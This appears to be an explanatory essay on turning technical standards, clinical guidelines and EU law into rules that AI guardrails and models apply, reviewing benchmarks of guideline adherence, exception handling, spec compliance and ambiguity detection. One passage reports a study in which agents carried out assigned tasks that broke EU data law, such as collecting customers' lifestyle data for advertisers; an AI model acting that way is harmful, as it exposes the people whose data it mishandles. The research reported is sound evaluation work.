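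Suppose an architect's agent uses a guardrail with a correct, fully verified version of the ramp clause. The agent asks to release a drawing of a 1:10 ramp with a rise of 150 mm at an existing building. The survey note reads "3,200 mm for ramp, landings deducted". The model that extracts the facts overlooks the last two words and deducts another 1,525 mm for a landing.

| | Actual site | Facts given to the guardrail |
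|---|---|---|
| Existing building | Yes | Yes |
| Rise | 150 mm | 150 mm |
| Length available | 3,200 mm | 1,675 mm |
| Length needed at 1:12 | 1,800 mm | 1,800 mm |
| Steeper slope necessary | No | Yes |
| Steepest slope allowed | 1:12 | 1:10 |
| Verdict on the 1:10 ramp | Block | Allow |

The guardrail releases a drawing that violates section 405.2, even though every line of the proof is valid. Blocking calls when facts are missing would not help, because the guardrail has a value for every fact. Using three models to read the note would help only if at least one of them detected that the surveyor had already deducted the landings.

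Something similar happened in the LeanGuard trials. A separate model turned each customer's conversation into a confirmation record, and in at least one case the record left out the customer's limit on what they would pay. The guardrail found a matching confirmation and allowed the call.

Developers can avoid some of these errors by taking facts from structured records, as LeanGuard does with order status and ownership. If a fact exists only in prose, the software can show the extracted value to someone who knows the case before the action goes ahead. A surveyor who saw "1,675 mm available" beside the drawing would probably notice that half the space was missing.

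## Models that read the standard directly

Even a fully verified formalization can return the wrong verdict if a model misreads a survey note. Since a model often has to read the case anyway, a developer might skip the formalization and have the model apply the standard directly, either from its prompt or from memory after training. This avoids the work of writing rules, and putting the text in the prompt keeps every qualifier. But models given the full text still often depart from it, especially when they also have to gather the facts.

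### A guideline in the prompt

Following a clinical guideline means asking the right questions in the right order and reaching the right decision. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, tested both by giving 16 models a guideline's text and a fictional patient. GPT-5.2 had converted each guideline into a decision tree, where each route is a series of conditions leading to one decision, and had written a patient for each route. The test used 7,458 of these patients and 440 English and Chinese guidelines. In one version the model read a summary of the case, and in the other it had to ask a simulated patient one question at a time.

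Chen and colleagues measure departures from the guideline's route with a pathway cost. A language model first scores how well each of the tested model's steps matches each of the guideline's steps, from 0 to 1. The distance between two steps is 1 minus that score. A program then pairs up the two sequences so that every step has at least one partner and the pairing never moves backwards. It picks the pairing with the smallest total distance and divides that total by the number of pairs, K:

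cost = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_K) / K

Suppose a guideline's steps are to check for jaundice, order a CT scan and then drain the bile duct. For simplicity, matching steps have a distance of 0 and all other pairs have a distance of 1.

| The model's steps | Distances in the best pairing | Pathway cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jaundice, scan, drainage | 0, 0, 0 | 0% |
| Jaundice, drainage | 0, 1, 0 | 33% |
| Jaundice, smoking history, scan, drainage | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 25% |

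If a model leaves out the scan, the program has to pair the guideline's scan with a step that doesn't match it. A harmless extra question about smoking adds almost as much to the measured distance, so the measure shows how far a model strayed from the written route, but not whether the patient would suffer. When two human reviewers judged which of two routes was closer, the measure matched their judgments 90 percent of the time, which is also how often they agreed with each other.

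| Model | Correct decisions, written case | Pathway cost, written case | Correct decisions, questioning | Pathway cost, questioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 76% | 41% | 27% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 32% | 45% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 45% | 29% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 28% | 24% | 67% |
| Average of all 16 | 65% | 40% | 25% | 67% |

GPT-5.4 followed the guideline most closely on written cases but made fewer correct decisions than Qwen3-235B. This can happen because a model may follow the guideline closely until a wrong step at the end, or reach the right decision by a different route. Two Qwen models that reason at length before answering had pathway costs 14 to 16 points higher than versions that answer immediately, with almost no gain in correct decisions.

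Accuracy fell by 40 points on average when models had to question the patient. Some models often failed to finish the conversation in the required format, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished 99 percent of its conversations and was still wrong in more than half. The guideline contained everything needed for the decision, so missing medical knowledge can't explain these errors. Some errors may come from the answer key, which is one model's reading of each guideline, although a check of a sample found problems in fewer than 1 percent of cases. Chen and colleagues left out guidelines that consist mainly of flowcharts. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer models may well do better.

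### Guidelines from memory

Without the guideline in its prompt, a model has to rely on what it learned in training. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines, using one generated conversation for each. The eight models tested were released between April 2024 and August 2025, so even the newest is more than a year old.

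The models recognized 71 to 90 percent of the guideline recommendations when a conversation contained them, but followed only 22 to 63 percent when they had to continue the conversation. DeepSeek-R1 recognized the most but followed half, while GPT-5 recognized 79 percent and followed 63 percent. A model's ability to recognize a recommendation is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will apply it. The models also named the right guideline for only 4 to 30 percent of the recommendations, which makes it hard for a clinician to check their advice against the source.

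A language model scored the replies, and its agreement with clinicians was fair to good (kappa 0.62 to 0.84, depending on the task). Some replies it marked wrong may have followed another country's guideline, since the recommendations came from nine countries and regions and two international bodies. The results also can't show how much supplying the text would help, because Tan and colleagues and Chen and colleagues used different models and tasks.

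### Exceptions to exceptions

Simpson and colleagues removed the problem of gathering facts by giving models the rules and every relevant fact in labeled fields. They wanted to see whether models could follow exception chains, such as this one from an invented law on spacecraft crews:

- A: crew members need 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence,
- B: unless they are 60 or older,
- C: but that exemption does not apply to orbital missions.
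- D: anyone with 1,000 flight hours is exempt in every case.

A person meets the requirement if A, or (B and not C), or D. A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence qualifies through D, the exemption for experienced pilots. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 rejected this person in every run, apparently because they treated the exemption as if it depended on age.

Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases right. Simpson and colleagues ran the model ten times on each of the other seven, and it failed all 70 times, so a majority vote over several runs would not have helped. Telling the model to consider each exemption separately reduced wrongful rejections from seven to four but caused 20 wrongful approvals, so accuracy fell from 90 to 65 percent.

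In April, the researchers repeated some of the tests with the same prompts and model names.

| Model | Rules | Correct in March | Correct in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Spacecraft crews | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Spacecraft crews | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Construction insurance | 56 of 58 | 58 of 58 |

A change of two cases could be chance. The improvement in Opus 4.6 is harder to attribute to chance, because most of the cases it now got right had failed on every earlier attempt. Something had changed under the same model name without an announcement. The results improved this time, but a hospital or insurer that had tested the model in March would have had no warning if they had got worse. OpenAI had also withdrawn GPT-5.3 by then, so nobody could repeat its test.

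Some of the reported failures came from faults in the testing. Simpson and colleagues first scored GPT-5.3 at 27 percent on a set of insurance exceptions, but raised the score to 64 percent after finding that their software had cut off some of its answers. They also withdrew a finding that GPT-5.4 did badly at low reasoning effort, after it got all 11 cases right in a new run. On 20 harder insurance cases, GPT-5.4 at low effort scored 20, while Opus 4.7 scored 18. Some models did fail on exception chains in early 2026, but the evidence doesn't support a lasting limit on what models can follow.

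The researchers' own engine, which runs compiled rules, scored 100 percent on all these tests. This was almost guaranteed, because the benchmark measures agreement with the same rules that the engine runs. The score shows that the engine applies its rules consistently, but it would be just as high if the rules misread the law. All three researchers work for Aethis, which develops the engine and is piloting it in UK immigration cases.

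Their tests on LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks, are more informative because other people wrote the cases and the answers. A model extracted the facts and the engine applied the rule. On hearsay, where the rule combines several conditions about out-of-court statements, this method raised Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 77 to 90 percent and Opus 4.7's from 83 to 86 percent. But the researchers had refined their hearsay rules while looking at the test cases. On six randomly chosen tasks, most of which involved classifying a single passage, the engine's lead over the two Claude models was not statistically significant.

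The wording of a prompt can matter more than the choice between an engine and a model. On one contract task, GPT-5.4 scored 93 percent without sample questions and answers in its prompt. With them, it answered "yes" to nearly everything and scored 54 percent.

### Answering directly or writing a program first

A model can also write a program for each case as it arrives. *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models the text of the rules and the facts of a case. The models either answered directly or translated the rules and facts into Prolog, which a solver ran. The table shows the best score any model achieved on deliberately difficult cases.

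| Task | Best direct answers | Best Prolog |
|---|---|---|
| Airline baggage fees | 38 | 91 |
| Federal tax owed | 41 | 44 |
| Yes-or-no tax questions | 70 | 53 |
| Immigration appeals | 72 | 66 |
| State housing law | 32 | 47 |

The first two rows give the percentage of correct answers, and the others give macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two possible answers. Each task had only 28 to 80 difficult cases, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Prolog had an advantage in this comparison because each model used it twice, with and without worked examples.

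The difference for baggage fees is too large to be chance, but it probably depended on the examples. OpenAI's o3 scored 91 with examples and 19 without them, compared with 38 when it answered directly. Every baggage case used the same airline policy, so the examples would have shown the model how to encode the rules it needed. This supports writing a good formalization once and reusing it, but not having a model write a new one for every case.

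The errors also varied by task. Dou and colleagues examined cases that three OpenAI models had failed on every attempt. In housing law, more than nine in ten errors came from applying the wrong rule, while most baggage fee errors were in arithmetic. When calculating tax, the models often chose the right rule but entered the wrong facts, such as a person's filing status. Most wrong Prolog answers came from programs that ran normally. Some programs failed to run, which at least alerts the user, whereas direct answers were more often wrong without any warning.

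Fine-tuning a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B, raised its baggage score from 16 to 60 when it had worked examples, but its score for tax owed stayed below 10. The eight models in the main comparison are from 2025, and Qwen2.5-32B is older.

### When the task conflicts with the text

A model may also fail to follow a standard in its prompt when the user or developer asks for something that conflicts with it. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* (Aithos Foundation, 2026) tested agents in ten simulated business settings where carrying out the assigned task would break EU law. In one, a telecom company's agent had to collect a customer's lifestyle data for advertisers during a routine change of plan. When the law wasn't mentioned, the agents complied with it in 31 percent of runs on average. Adding the text of the law, an instruction to follow it and worked examples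 of the violations raised the average to 44 percent, and the best model reached about 70 percent.

Readers pointed out in the comments that the title is misleading, because the agents' instructions told them to do the illegal thing. The study measures which of two conflicting instructions the agents follow. Such a conflict is still realistic. For example, an architect's agent might have the ADA Standards in its prompt and a client who wants a ramp too short to comply, to save a flower bed. If the agent draws that ramp, a guardrail can still hold back the drawing.

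### Training on a written specification

Developers have trained models on written documents mainly to shape their general conduct. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which trains a model to recall the relevant policy and reason about it before it answers. The basic method has four steps:

1. Developers write a policy for each category of request. In *STAR-1* (2025), which applies the method to eight safety categories, each policy states an objective and rules for responding.
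2. They sort the training prompts into these categories. A request for a deceptive email to steal banking details, for example, belongs under privacy.
3. A reasoning model receives each prompt with the matching policy, and writes out its reasoning and an answer.
4. The developers train the final model on the prompt, reasoning and answer without the policy, so that it learns to supply the policy from memory.

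OpenAI then used reinforcement learning, with a grader that could see the policy. The examples can be written by the model being trained or by a different one. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behavior in models trained this way to the base model, so the training does not fully replace what the model learned earlier. Anthropic uses a broader mixture for Claude: documents consistent with its constitution (its written principles for the model), examples of good answers to difficult questions, and reinforcement learning in varied settings.

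Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should report how well such models follow their developers' documents, and OpenAI has begun to do so. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short prompts covering the text-only parts of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Compliance rose from 72 percent for GPT-4o to 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87 percent for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Part of the rise reflects changes OpenAI made to the Model Spec after training the older models. GPT-5 Thinking also graded the answers, so it may have favored its own. The prompts were everyday requests, with no attempts to trick the model.

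GPT-4o did much worse on a harsher test in *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026), failing 71 percent of the hard constraints that applied to it in the Model Spec. Of the hard constraints that applied to them in Anthropic's constitution, one Claude model failed none and another failed 9 percent. The test used four prompts per rule, ranging from a plain request to adversarial pressure, and left out rules about prohibited content, which models follow most reliably. The main judge was an Anthropic model. Changing the judge moved one model's overall score by as much as 0.22 on a 0-to-1 scale, although the ranking of the models stayed the same. An adherence figure therefore means little without the prompts and the judge used to produce it. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that the Model Spec contradicts itself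 in at least five places, so no model could score perfectly in every situation.

It is also unclear how much of this adherence comes from training on the particular document. After adjusting for each document's difficulty, Rhodes and Singer could not show that models followed their own developer's document any better than other models did. *SpecEval* (Ahmed et al., 2026) tested 16 models from six developers and found gaps of up to 20 percent in how consistently models met their own developer's published guidelines. It also found that adherence partly carries over between documents, so Anthropic's models may do well on some parts of OpenAI's specification. These documents share many aims, such as honesty, so a generally well-behaved model will satisfy much of any of them. General good behavior is not enough to follow a technical standard, where a model has to know, for example, that a ramp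 may have a slope of 1:12 but not 1:10.

### Choosing a route

Prompting works best where a clause depends on context and a qualified person will review the answer. A model can read a whole site survey, detect that the surveyor has already deducted the landings, and explain why a steep ramp may or may not be necessary. A compiled rule can use only the facts that someone thought to include. Prompting also makes sense for a standard that an organization applies a few times a year, since encoding it might take more work than it would ever save.

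Repeatability matters more when there are many similar cases. A model that reads the full text each time can change its verdict between runs, as GPT-5.5 did in Mazza and Levi's tests, so a building department could reject one drawing and approve an identical one the next day. Compiled rules are also faster and cheaper to run. Simpson and colleagues report that the engine takes under a millisecond per case, while GPT-5.4 takes two to five seconds and costs about two cents.

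Auditing a prompted model takes more work than auditing compiled rules because reviewers have to check individual answers. A correct decision doesn't show that the model followed the standard, as the clinical pathways demonstrate. With compiled rules, reviewers can check each rule once and then concentrate on the facts. But if a model writes a new program for each case, reviewers have to check every program.

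Prompting looks easiest to update because the developer only has to replace the document, but the model can also change, as Opus 4.6 did, and the same document may then produce different answers. Compiled rules avoid this only if ordinary code supplies the facts. If a model extracts them, updating that model can change verdicts even when the rules don't change. With either approach, the developer needs a set of cases with known answers to rerun after every change to the standard or the model. Using a dated version of a model helps until the provider retires it.

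Training is the weakest choice for a standard with exact limits and regular new editions, because the model may mix up the editions. It is more useful as preparation for the other methods, because a model trained to consult written rules may make better use of a standard in its prompt. None of these studies tested this on a technical standard.

Developers can also combine the routes within one clause. Suppose a compiled ramp checker leaves the judgment of what is "necessary" to the inspector. A model could draft an answer and quote the survey lines it relied on, and the inspector could check those lines against the site before approving the drawing.

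## Clauses with more than one reasonable reading

An inspector who reviews a model's draft answer about a steep ramp still has to decide what "necessary" means, and two careful inspectors may decide differently. The standard does not settle which reading is faithful. A program returns a result anyway, using whichever reading its programmer or a language model happened to choose. Developers therefore need to find these choices before the program runs and give them to someone entitled to make them.

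### Five ways a clause can leave the answer open

A sentence is syntactically ambiguous if its grammar allows more than one structure. Article 5(1)(g) of the EU's AI Act bans systems that use biometric data, such as facial measurements, to infer a person's race, political opinions or sexual orientation. It exempts the labelling or filtering of "lawfully acquired biometric datasets" and continues "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". The grammar does not show whether "lawfully acquired" also applies to the data that police categorize.

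A vague term, such as "conventional industry tolerances" in the ADA Standards, has no exact boundary. The maximum ramp slope is 1:12, or 8.33 percent. A finished ramp at 8.4 percent is presumably within the tolerance and one at 10 percent presumably is not, but the Standards set no cutoff between them.

Open texture concerns cases that the drafters did not foresee. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated it with a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but people can argue about bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart argued that such a rule still has a core of settled meaning, which is enough to decide many disputes. The ADA definition of a ramp, a walking surface steeper than 1:20, has a similar core. But suppose a doorstep lies flat until someone presses a button, then tilts to 1:10. A more precise slope in the definition would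 not determine whether the doorstep is a ramp while it lies flat.

Sometimes the text does not address a question. Section 405.2 limits the slope of a ramp run but does not give the length over which an inspector should measure it. A ramp that averages 1:12 can contain a foot-long stretch at 1:10. A programmer has to pick a measuring length, and the program's output will not show that the choice was the programmer's.

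Drafters also leave some questions open on purpose. *From Regulation to Implementation* (Bücheler, Watson and Richards, 2026) notes that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires organizations to assess the privacy risks of high-risk data processing but lets them choose the method. A programmer who mistakes this choice for a gap and fills it with one fixed method makes an optional method mandatory. The word "consider" in NICE guidelines leaves clinicians a similar choice.

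### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

Even a rule that compares two numbers can leave a lot to interpretation. In 2013, Lisa Shay and three colleagues had 52 programmers, working separately, write software to issue speeding tickets. All of them used the same data on a car's speed and the speed limit along the route of an hour-long commute. According to *Strict-ish liability?*, on the blog Practical Ethics, the programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

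Much of the spread arose because the law did not define what counts as one offence. Suppose a sensor records the speed once a second, and a driver spends a minute above the limit except for one second halfway through. A program that counts each reading above the limit issues 59 tickets. One that counts unbroken stretches issues two, and one that ignores brief dips issues a single ticket.

Tolerance was another source of disagreement. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) points out that police officers usually overlook the first 5 to 10 miles per hour over the limit, but the posted limit does not include this tolerance. On hills, the test car exceeded the limit even with cruise control set exactly to it. Some programmers in the group told to implement the letter of the law found that their programs issued far more tickets than an officer would.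 Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the researchers later asked the programmers whether they would drive on roads policed by their own software. All but one refused, and she agreed only if she could write in a secret exception for herself.

Hartzog argues in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that lenient enforcement is worth preserving because lawmakers wrote many laws expecting it. The argument is weaker for a standard that states its own tolerances, as the ADA Standards do. A ramp checker that copied local inspectors' tendency to pass every slope up to 1:11 might approve ramps that violate the standard.

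### Coders with legal training

The programmers' lack of legal training may explain some of their disagreement, but three legally trained coders also produced different encodings of parts of Australia's Copyright Act. They used a defeasible logic with operators for obligation and permission. In the first week they worked alone, and one of them left out the obligation operator when encoding a list of matters that a decision-maker "shall" consider. In the second week they agreed on a list of key terms before encoding other sections separately. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) compares their results with those of a later experiment, in which two groups of four students in Dhaka encoded nearly the same sections after training in a fixed method for naming terms and building rules.

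| Coders | Conditions | Same terms | Same rules | Same rules, ignoring wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three trained coders | Working alone | 4% | 0% | 17% |
| Three trained coders | After agreeing on terms | 58% | 1% | 39% |
| Two student groups | Working independently | 47% | 18% | 38% |
| Two student groups | Monitored by the researchers | 89% | 87% | 97% |

Even after the three coders agreed on terms, most of their rules differed. To exclude computer programs from a rental right, for example, one coder put a "not" inside a single rule, while another wrote three rules. The students agreed on almost everything while the researchers monitored them and on much less afterwards, so the guidance may have mattered more than the method. The provisions also changed between conditions in both experiments, and some may have been harder than others.

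These percentages also measure how similar the encodings look, which can be misleading. Comparing the verdicts they produce is more informative. One coder may write "if A or B, then C" as a single rule and another as two, but both versions give the same verdict in every case. Other encodings may differ by only one condition and give opposite verdicts on real buildings.

### Finding the cases that separate two encodings

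Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, do this without needing an answer key. They had nine language models encode ten provisions of EU law, including parts of the GDPR and the AI Act, and searched for cases on which the encodings disagree. The method has five steps:

1. Each model writes the provision as a tree. At the root is a yes-or-no conclusion, such as whether the Act prohibits an AI practice. The branches combine conditions with "and", "or" and their negations.
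2. Claude Opus 4.6 matches the parts of the nine trees that express the same legal concept.
3. For each pair of trees, the most detailed concepts that both contain become the inputs, so that the same facts can go into each.
4. A solver finds combinations of facts on which the two trees disagree, and removes any fact that the disagreement does not depend on.
5. Claude Opus 4.6 turns a selection of these minimal cases into short scenarios that a lawyer can judge.

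The fourth step uses exclusive or (XOR, ⊕), which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. If *f*_A and *f*_B are the verdicts of two encodings, the disagreement function is *f*_A ⊕ *f*_B.

Take two encodings of the ramp clause. Encoding A is complete, while B has lost the condition that the steeper slope must be necessary. Let G mean that the slope is at most 1:12, E that the site already exists, T that the ramp is within the limits of the table, and N that lack of space makes the slope necessary. Then

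```
A       = G or (E and T and N)
B       = G or (E and T)
A xor B = (not G) and E and T and (not N)
```

Four yes-or-no facts give 16 combinations, and the encodings disagree on only one. The first row of the table shows that case, and each other row changes one fact.

| Slope at most 1:12 | Existing site | Within table limits | Necessary | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | No | Fail | Pass |
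| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Pass | Pass |
| No | No | Yes | No | Fail | Fail |
| No | Yes | No | No | Fail | Fail |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pass | Pass |

Changing any fact ends the disagreement, so the case is minimal. In words, it might read: "An old library plans a 1:10 ramp to a door five inches above the pavement. There are 72 inches of space, and a 1:12 ramp would need 60. Does the 1:10 ramp comply?" A building official can answer that without reading any code, and the answer shows that B is wrong.

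This works because N is an input to both encodings. Vernie and Grabmair, however, count only concepts that appear in both trees as inputs. Encoding B has nothing that corresponds to necessity, so the comparison would omit N and the two encodings would look equivalent. Lost qualifiers are among the most common extraction errors, so developers who use the method should keep unmatched conditions as inputs.

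The same search can expose a real ambiguity, such as the two readings of "such slopes" in the ramp clause. Suppose encoding C checks whether a 1:12 ramp is too long for the space, while encoding D checks whether every slope gentler than the proposed one is too long. They disagree about the earlier example of a 1:9 ramp with 700 mm of space, and neither is plainly wrong. The solver reports mistakes and ambiguities in the same form, so a person has to tell them apart.

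The solver would also report a case in which a 1:12 ramp fits but no ramp gentler than 1:9 does. This is impossible because 1:12 is gentler than 1:9, but the solver treats the two conditions as unrelated unless someone states the connection. Vernie and Grabmair's search includes no such connections, so some of the disagreements they counted may be impossible too.

### Nine models and ten EU provisions

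The nine models produced 90 trees, which made 360 pairs. Vernie and Grabmair set aside 56 pairs that had too little in common for a useful comparison. About half of the remaining 304 disagreed on at least one case, and some pairs had thousands of minimal cases, up to 58,283.

How much structure two trees shared barely predicted how many such cases they disagreed on (rank correlation 0.09). Even among the quarter of pairs that shared the most structure, 58 percent disagreed on at least one case. A reviewer who finds the same boxes in two diagrams therefore cannot assume that they give the same verdicts, because replacing an "or" with an "and" can change the verdicts without moving any boxes.

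Eight of the nine models split evenly over how to read the law enforcement exemption in Article 5 of the AI Act. In the scenario, a company sells police forces a system that infers race from faces, and the police would not use it to label or filter lawfully acquired data. The encodings by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5 allowed the system because they treated law enforcement as an exemption in its own right. Those by Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and Mistral Large 3 prohibited it because they also required lawfully acquired data. DeepSeek-V3.2 structured its tree so that this choice did not arise.

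People disagree about the same words. The European Commission's guidelines treat law enforcement as one example within a single exemption, while civil society groups argue that the text supports a narrower reading. A more capable model could not settle the disagreement by reading the sentence more carefully. Each model encoded each provision only once, so the split between models shows that both readings are possible, but not that a given model would choose the same reading again.

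Other disagreements were plain errors. Under the EU's directive on unfair contract terms, a term can be unfair only if the parties did not negotiate it individually. Kimi K2.5's encoding classified a term as not negotiated only if the seller had drafted it in advance and could not prove any negotiation. In the scenario, a gym manager improvises a clause limiting the gym's liability and gives the customer no say in it. The clause was not unfair under Kimi's encoding, because nobody had drafted it in advance, but it was unfair under the encodings by Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1. Vernie and Grabmair agree that it is unfair, since the rule about proof is a procedural protection for consumers and not a further condition.

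In the same example, both Kimi and GLM-5.1 treated advance drafting as part of the definition of a term that was not negotiated, but the directive gives it only as one case that always counts as not negotiated. The method could not find this error because both encodings contained it, and Vernie and Grabmair noticed it only by reading the trees. Similarly, if all nine models had dropped "necessary" from the ramp clause, they would all have given the same wrong answer about the library ramp.

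The models also worked from the text of a single article, without the related articles, official guidance or case law that a lawyer would consult. Some of the disagreements would probably disappear if the models had these sources. The concept matching is also uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent of three candidates over repeated runs, but Vernie and Grabmair could not measure whether its matches were correct, and they noticed some matches it had missed.

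### Vague instructions and repeated runs

Developers sometimes look for ambiguity by running one model several times and checking whether its answers vary. Bücheler and colleagues ran such a test in a study published in August 2026. Five models wrote two kinds of compliance document from prompts at four levels of detail, with 20 runs of each combination, for 800 outputs in all. The first document was the section of an EU battery passport that lists a battery's materials, for which an industry body publishes a template. The second was the GDPR risk assessment, which has no fixed format.

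The consistency score measures how reliably the same fields appear from run to run, with a maximum of 1. The last column of the table covers Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Ministral 8B, the three models whose assessments varied most.

| Prompt | Battery passport: consistency | Battery passport: matches the required file format | Risk assessment: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides what to include | 0.96–1.00 | 90% | 0.43–0.57 |
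| Text of the regulation | 1.00 | 98% | 0.49–0.51 |
| Short instructions | 0.77–1.00 | 60% | 0.57–0.62 |
| Detailed instructions | 1.00 | 5% | 0.77–0.78 |

Vague prompts hardly affected the consistency of the battery passports, except for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose consistency fell to 0.77 with the short instructions. As the prompts became more detailed, the share of files that matched the required format fell from 98 to 5 percent, perhaps because the most detailed prompt included the full template and the models attempted a more complicated file. Only 13 of the 400 passports passed every structural check. Apart from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the models were small or old by late 2026, so current ones may follow the format better.

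More detailed prompts made the three models' risk assessments more consistent. The most detailed prompt replaced the four parts that the GDPR requires with a list of 21 items, so the researchers had already made choices that the regulation leaves to each organization. Two assessments with different headings can both comply, so a low score here is not necessarily a failure.

A high consistency score does not show that the text is clear. The score counts which fields appear, regardless of what they contain. A model that reads "such slopes" the same way in all 20 runs would look perfectly consistent, and its developer would not learn from the score that another reading exists. Comparing encodings from several models is more likely to reveal the other reading.

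### Asking, keeping both readings, recording and escalating

When a developer finds a clause with two reasonable readings, the best outcome is an answer from the body that wrote or enforces the standard. This suits syntactic ambiguity and gaps in the text, because one answer settles every later case of the same kind. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) describes such a service in South Korea, where the Ministry of Government Legislation issues dated interpretations that officials generally follow but that do not bind the courts. Not every standard has such a body, and a reply may take too long for the project. Asking the user is quicker, but the user often has an interest in the result, as when a client who wants a short ramp prefers the reading that allows it.

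Until an answer arrives, the program can apply both readings. For a 1:9 ramp with a rise of 70 mm at an existing site, encodings C and D both reject the ramp if there is at least 840 mm of space, because a 1:12 ramp would fit. Both accept it if there is exactly 630 mm, the length of the ramp itself. They disagree only between those two lengths, so nobody has to resolve the ambiguity until such a ramp turns up. Keeping every combination of readings soon becomes impractical, since ten clauses with two readings each would need 1,024 versions of the program. Developers can avoid most of these versions by comparing readings one clause at a time. Records of past decisions can also show which reading people use in practice. Bae found that company disclosures favored one reading of a contested Korean rule in 130 of the 189 cases where the choice of reading mattered, though that did not settle what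 the rule means.

Often a developer has to pick one reading so that the program can run. The choice should then go on record, along with a case that separates the alternatives. For the ramp clause, the note might read:

- Clause: 405.2, exception, "such slopes".
- Reading chosen: the proposed slope must be the gentlest that fits.
- Alternative: any slope within the table is acceptable if a 1:12 ramp does not fit.
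- Separating case: a 1:9 ramp with a 70 mm rise and 700 mm of space fails under the chosen reading and passes under the alternative.
- Decided by, and on what date.

If an official interpretation later favors the alternative, the developer knows which line to change and which past verdicts to check. The clause's purpose may help the developer choose a reading, and the note can record that reason too. The speed limit researchers wanted people with rule-making authority to make such decisions, warned against leaving them to outside contractors, and wanted the code kept open to inspection. An inspector can challenge a note like this more easily than a condition buried in a program.

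With vague terms and open texture, nobody can list all the difficult cases in advance, so the program can decide the clear cases and escalate the rest to a person. It could pass any ramp up to 1:12, reject a new one at 1:6, and send the tilting doorstep to an inspector along with the clause and the competing readings. If the drafters deliberately left a choice to someone, the program should refer the question to that person. For example, a clinician who knows the patient should decide whether to follow a "consider" recommendation, even if the program could make a plausible guess.

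Escalation is useful only if it is selective. An inspector who has to rule on "necessary" for every drawing gains little from the software and may start approving its suggestions without reading them. If the software applies both readings first, the inspector sees only the ramps where the results differ.

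## Clauses that conflict

Two clauses can each be perfectly clear and still be impossible to follow together. Suppose a standard for hospital buildings contains these two clauses (both invented):

- Clause 4, added in 2012: doors to medicine stores shall need a key from both sides.
- Clause 9, added in 2022: every door shall open from the inside without a key.

No door to a medicine store can comply with both clauses. Reading them more closely does not resolve the conflict, so someone has to decide which clause prevails, or the committee has to rewrite one of them.

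### What counts as a conflict

Most requirements have the form "if P, then Q", where P is the situation in which the clause applies and Q is what it requires. Two clauses conflict if

- P₁ and P₂ are both true in some possible situation, and
- no action in that situation satisfies both Q₁ and Q₂.

Two clauses conflict if a situation could arise in which complying with both is impossible. Clauses 4 and 9 therefore conflict, even though a hospital without a medicine store can comply with both.

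An exception differs from a conflict because the drafters have already decided which rule applies. If clause 9 began "Except at medicine stores", there would be no conflict. The 1:12 limit and the steeper slopes in section 405.2 of the ADA Standards would appear to conflict only if a program dropped the word "Exception".

Other apparent conflicts disappear in context. Marks (2026), in *SSRN Review & Roundup*, gives the example of one tax provision that requires a payment of $10 and another that requires $20. If the first sets a minimum, a taxpayer who pays $20 complies with both.

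Permissions are harder to classify. If clause 4 said that medicine stores "may" have such locks, a hospital could comply with both clauses by not installing them, so the clauses would not conflict under the definition above. Vranes (2006) argues in *The Definition of 'Norm Conflict' in International Law and Legal Theory* that a definition this narrow is a mistake, because the usual rules for resolving conflicts could never give effect to a permission. The ramp exception would be useless if owners were expected to comply with both rules by never building a steep ramp. A developer can keep the narrow definition for counting conflicts, but should list clashes between "may" and "shall not" separately, since the drafters presumably meant people to be able to use the permission.

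### Two guidelines for one patient

Separate documents can also conflict when they apply to the same case. Dumbreck, Flynn and colleagues (2015), in *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions*, examined 12 NICE guidelines published between 2006 and 2011. They took the drugs recommended for type 2 diabetes, depression and heart failure, and looked up their interactions in the *British National Formulary*, the standard UK reference on medicines.

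| Guideline | Potentially serious interactions with other recommended drugs | Drugs to avoid or adjust because of another disease |
|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 133 | 32 |
| Depression | 89 | 6 |
| Heart failure | 111 | 10 |

For example, the depression guideline recommended SSRI antidepressants as the first choice, which raise the risk of bleeding in patients who also take aspirin or anti-inflammatory painkillers. Patients may need these after a heart attack or for arthritis. The depression guideline mentioned this risk, but the diabetes guideline mentioned only two of its 133 drug interactions and the heart failure guideline mentioned none of its 111. Almost all the problems with other diseases involved chronic kidney disease, so a developer who combines guidelines could start there.

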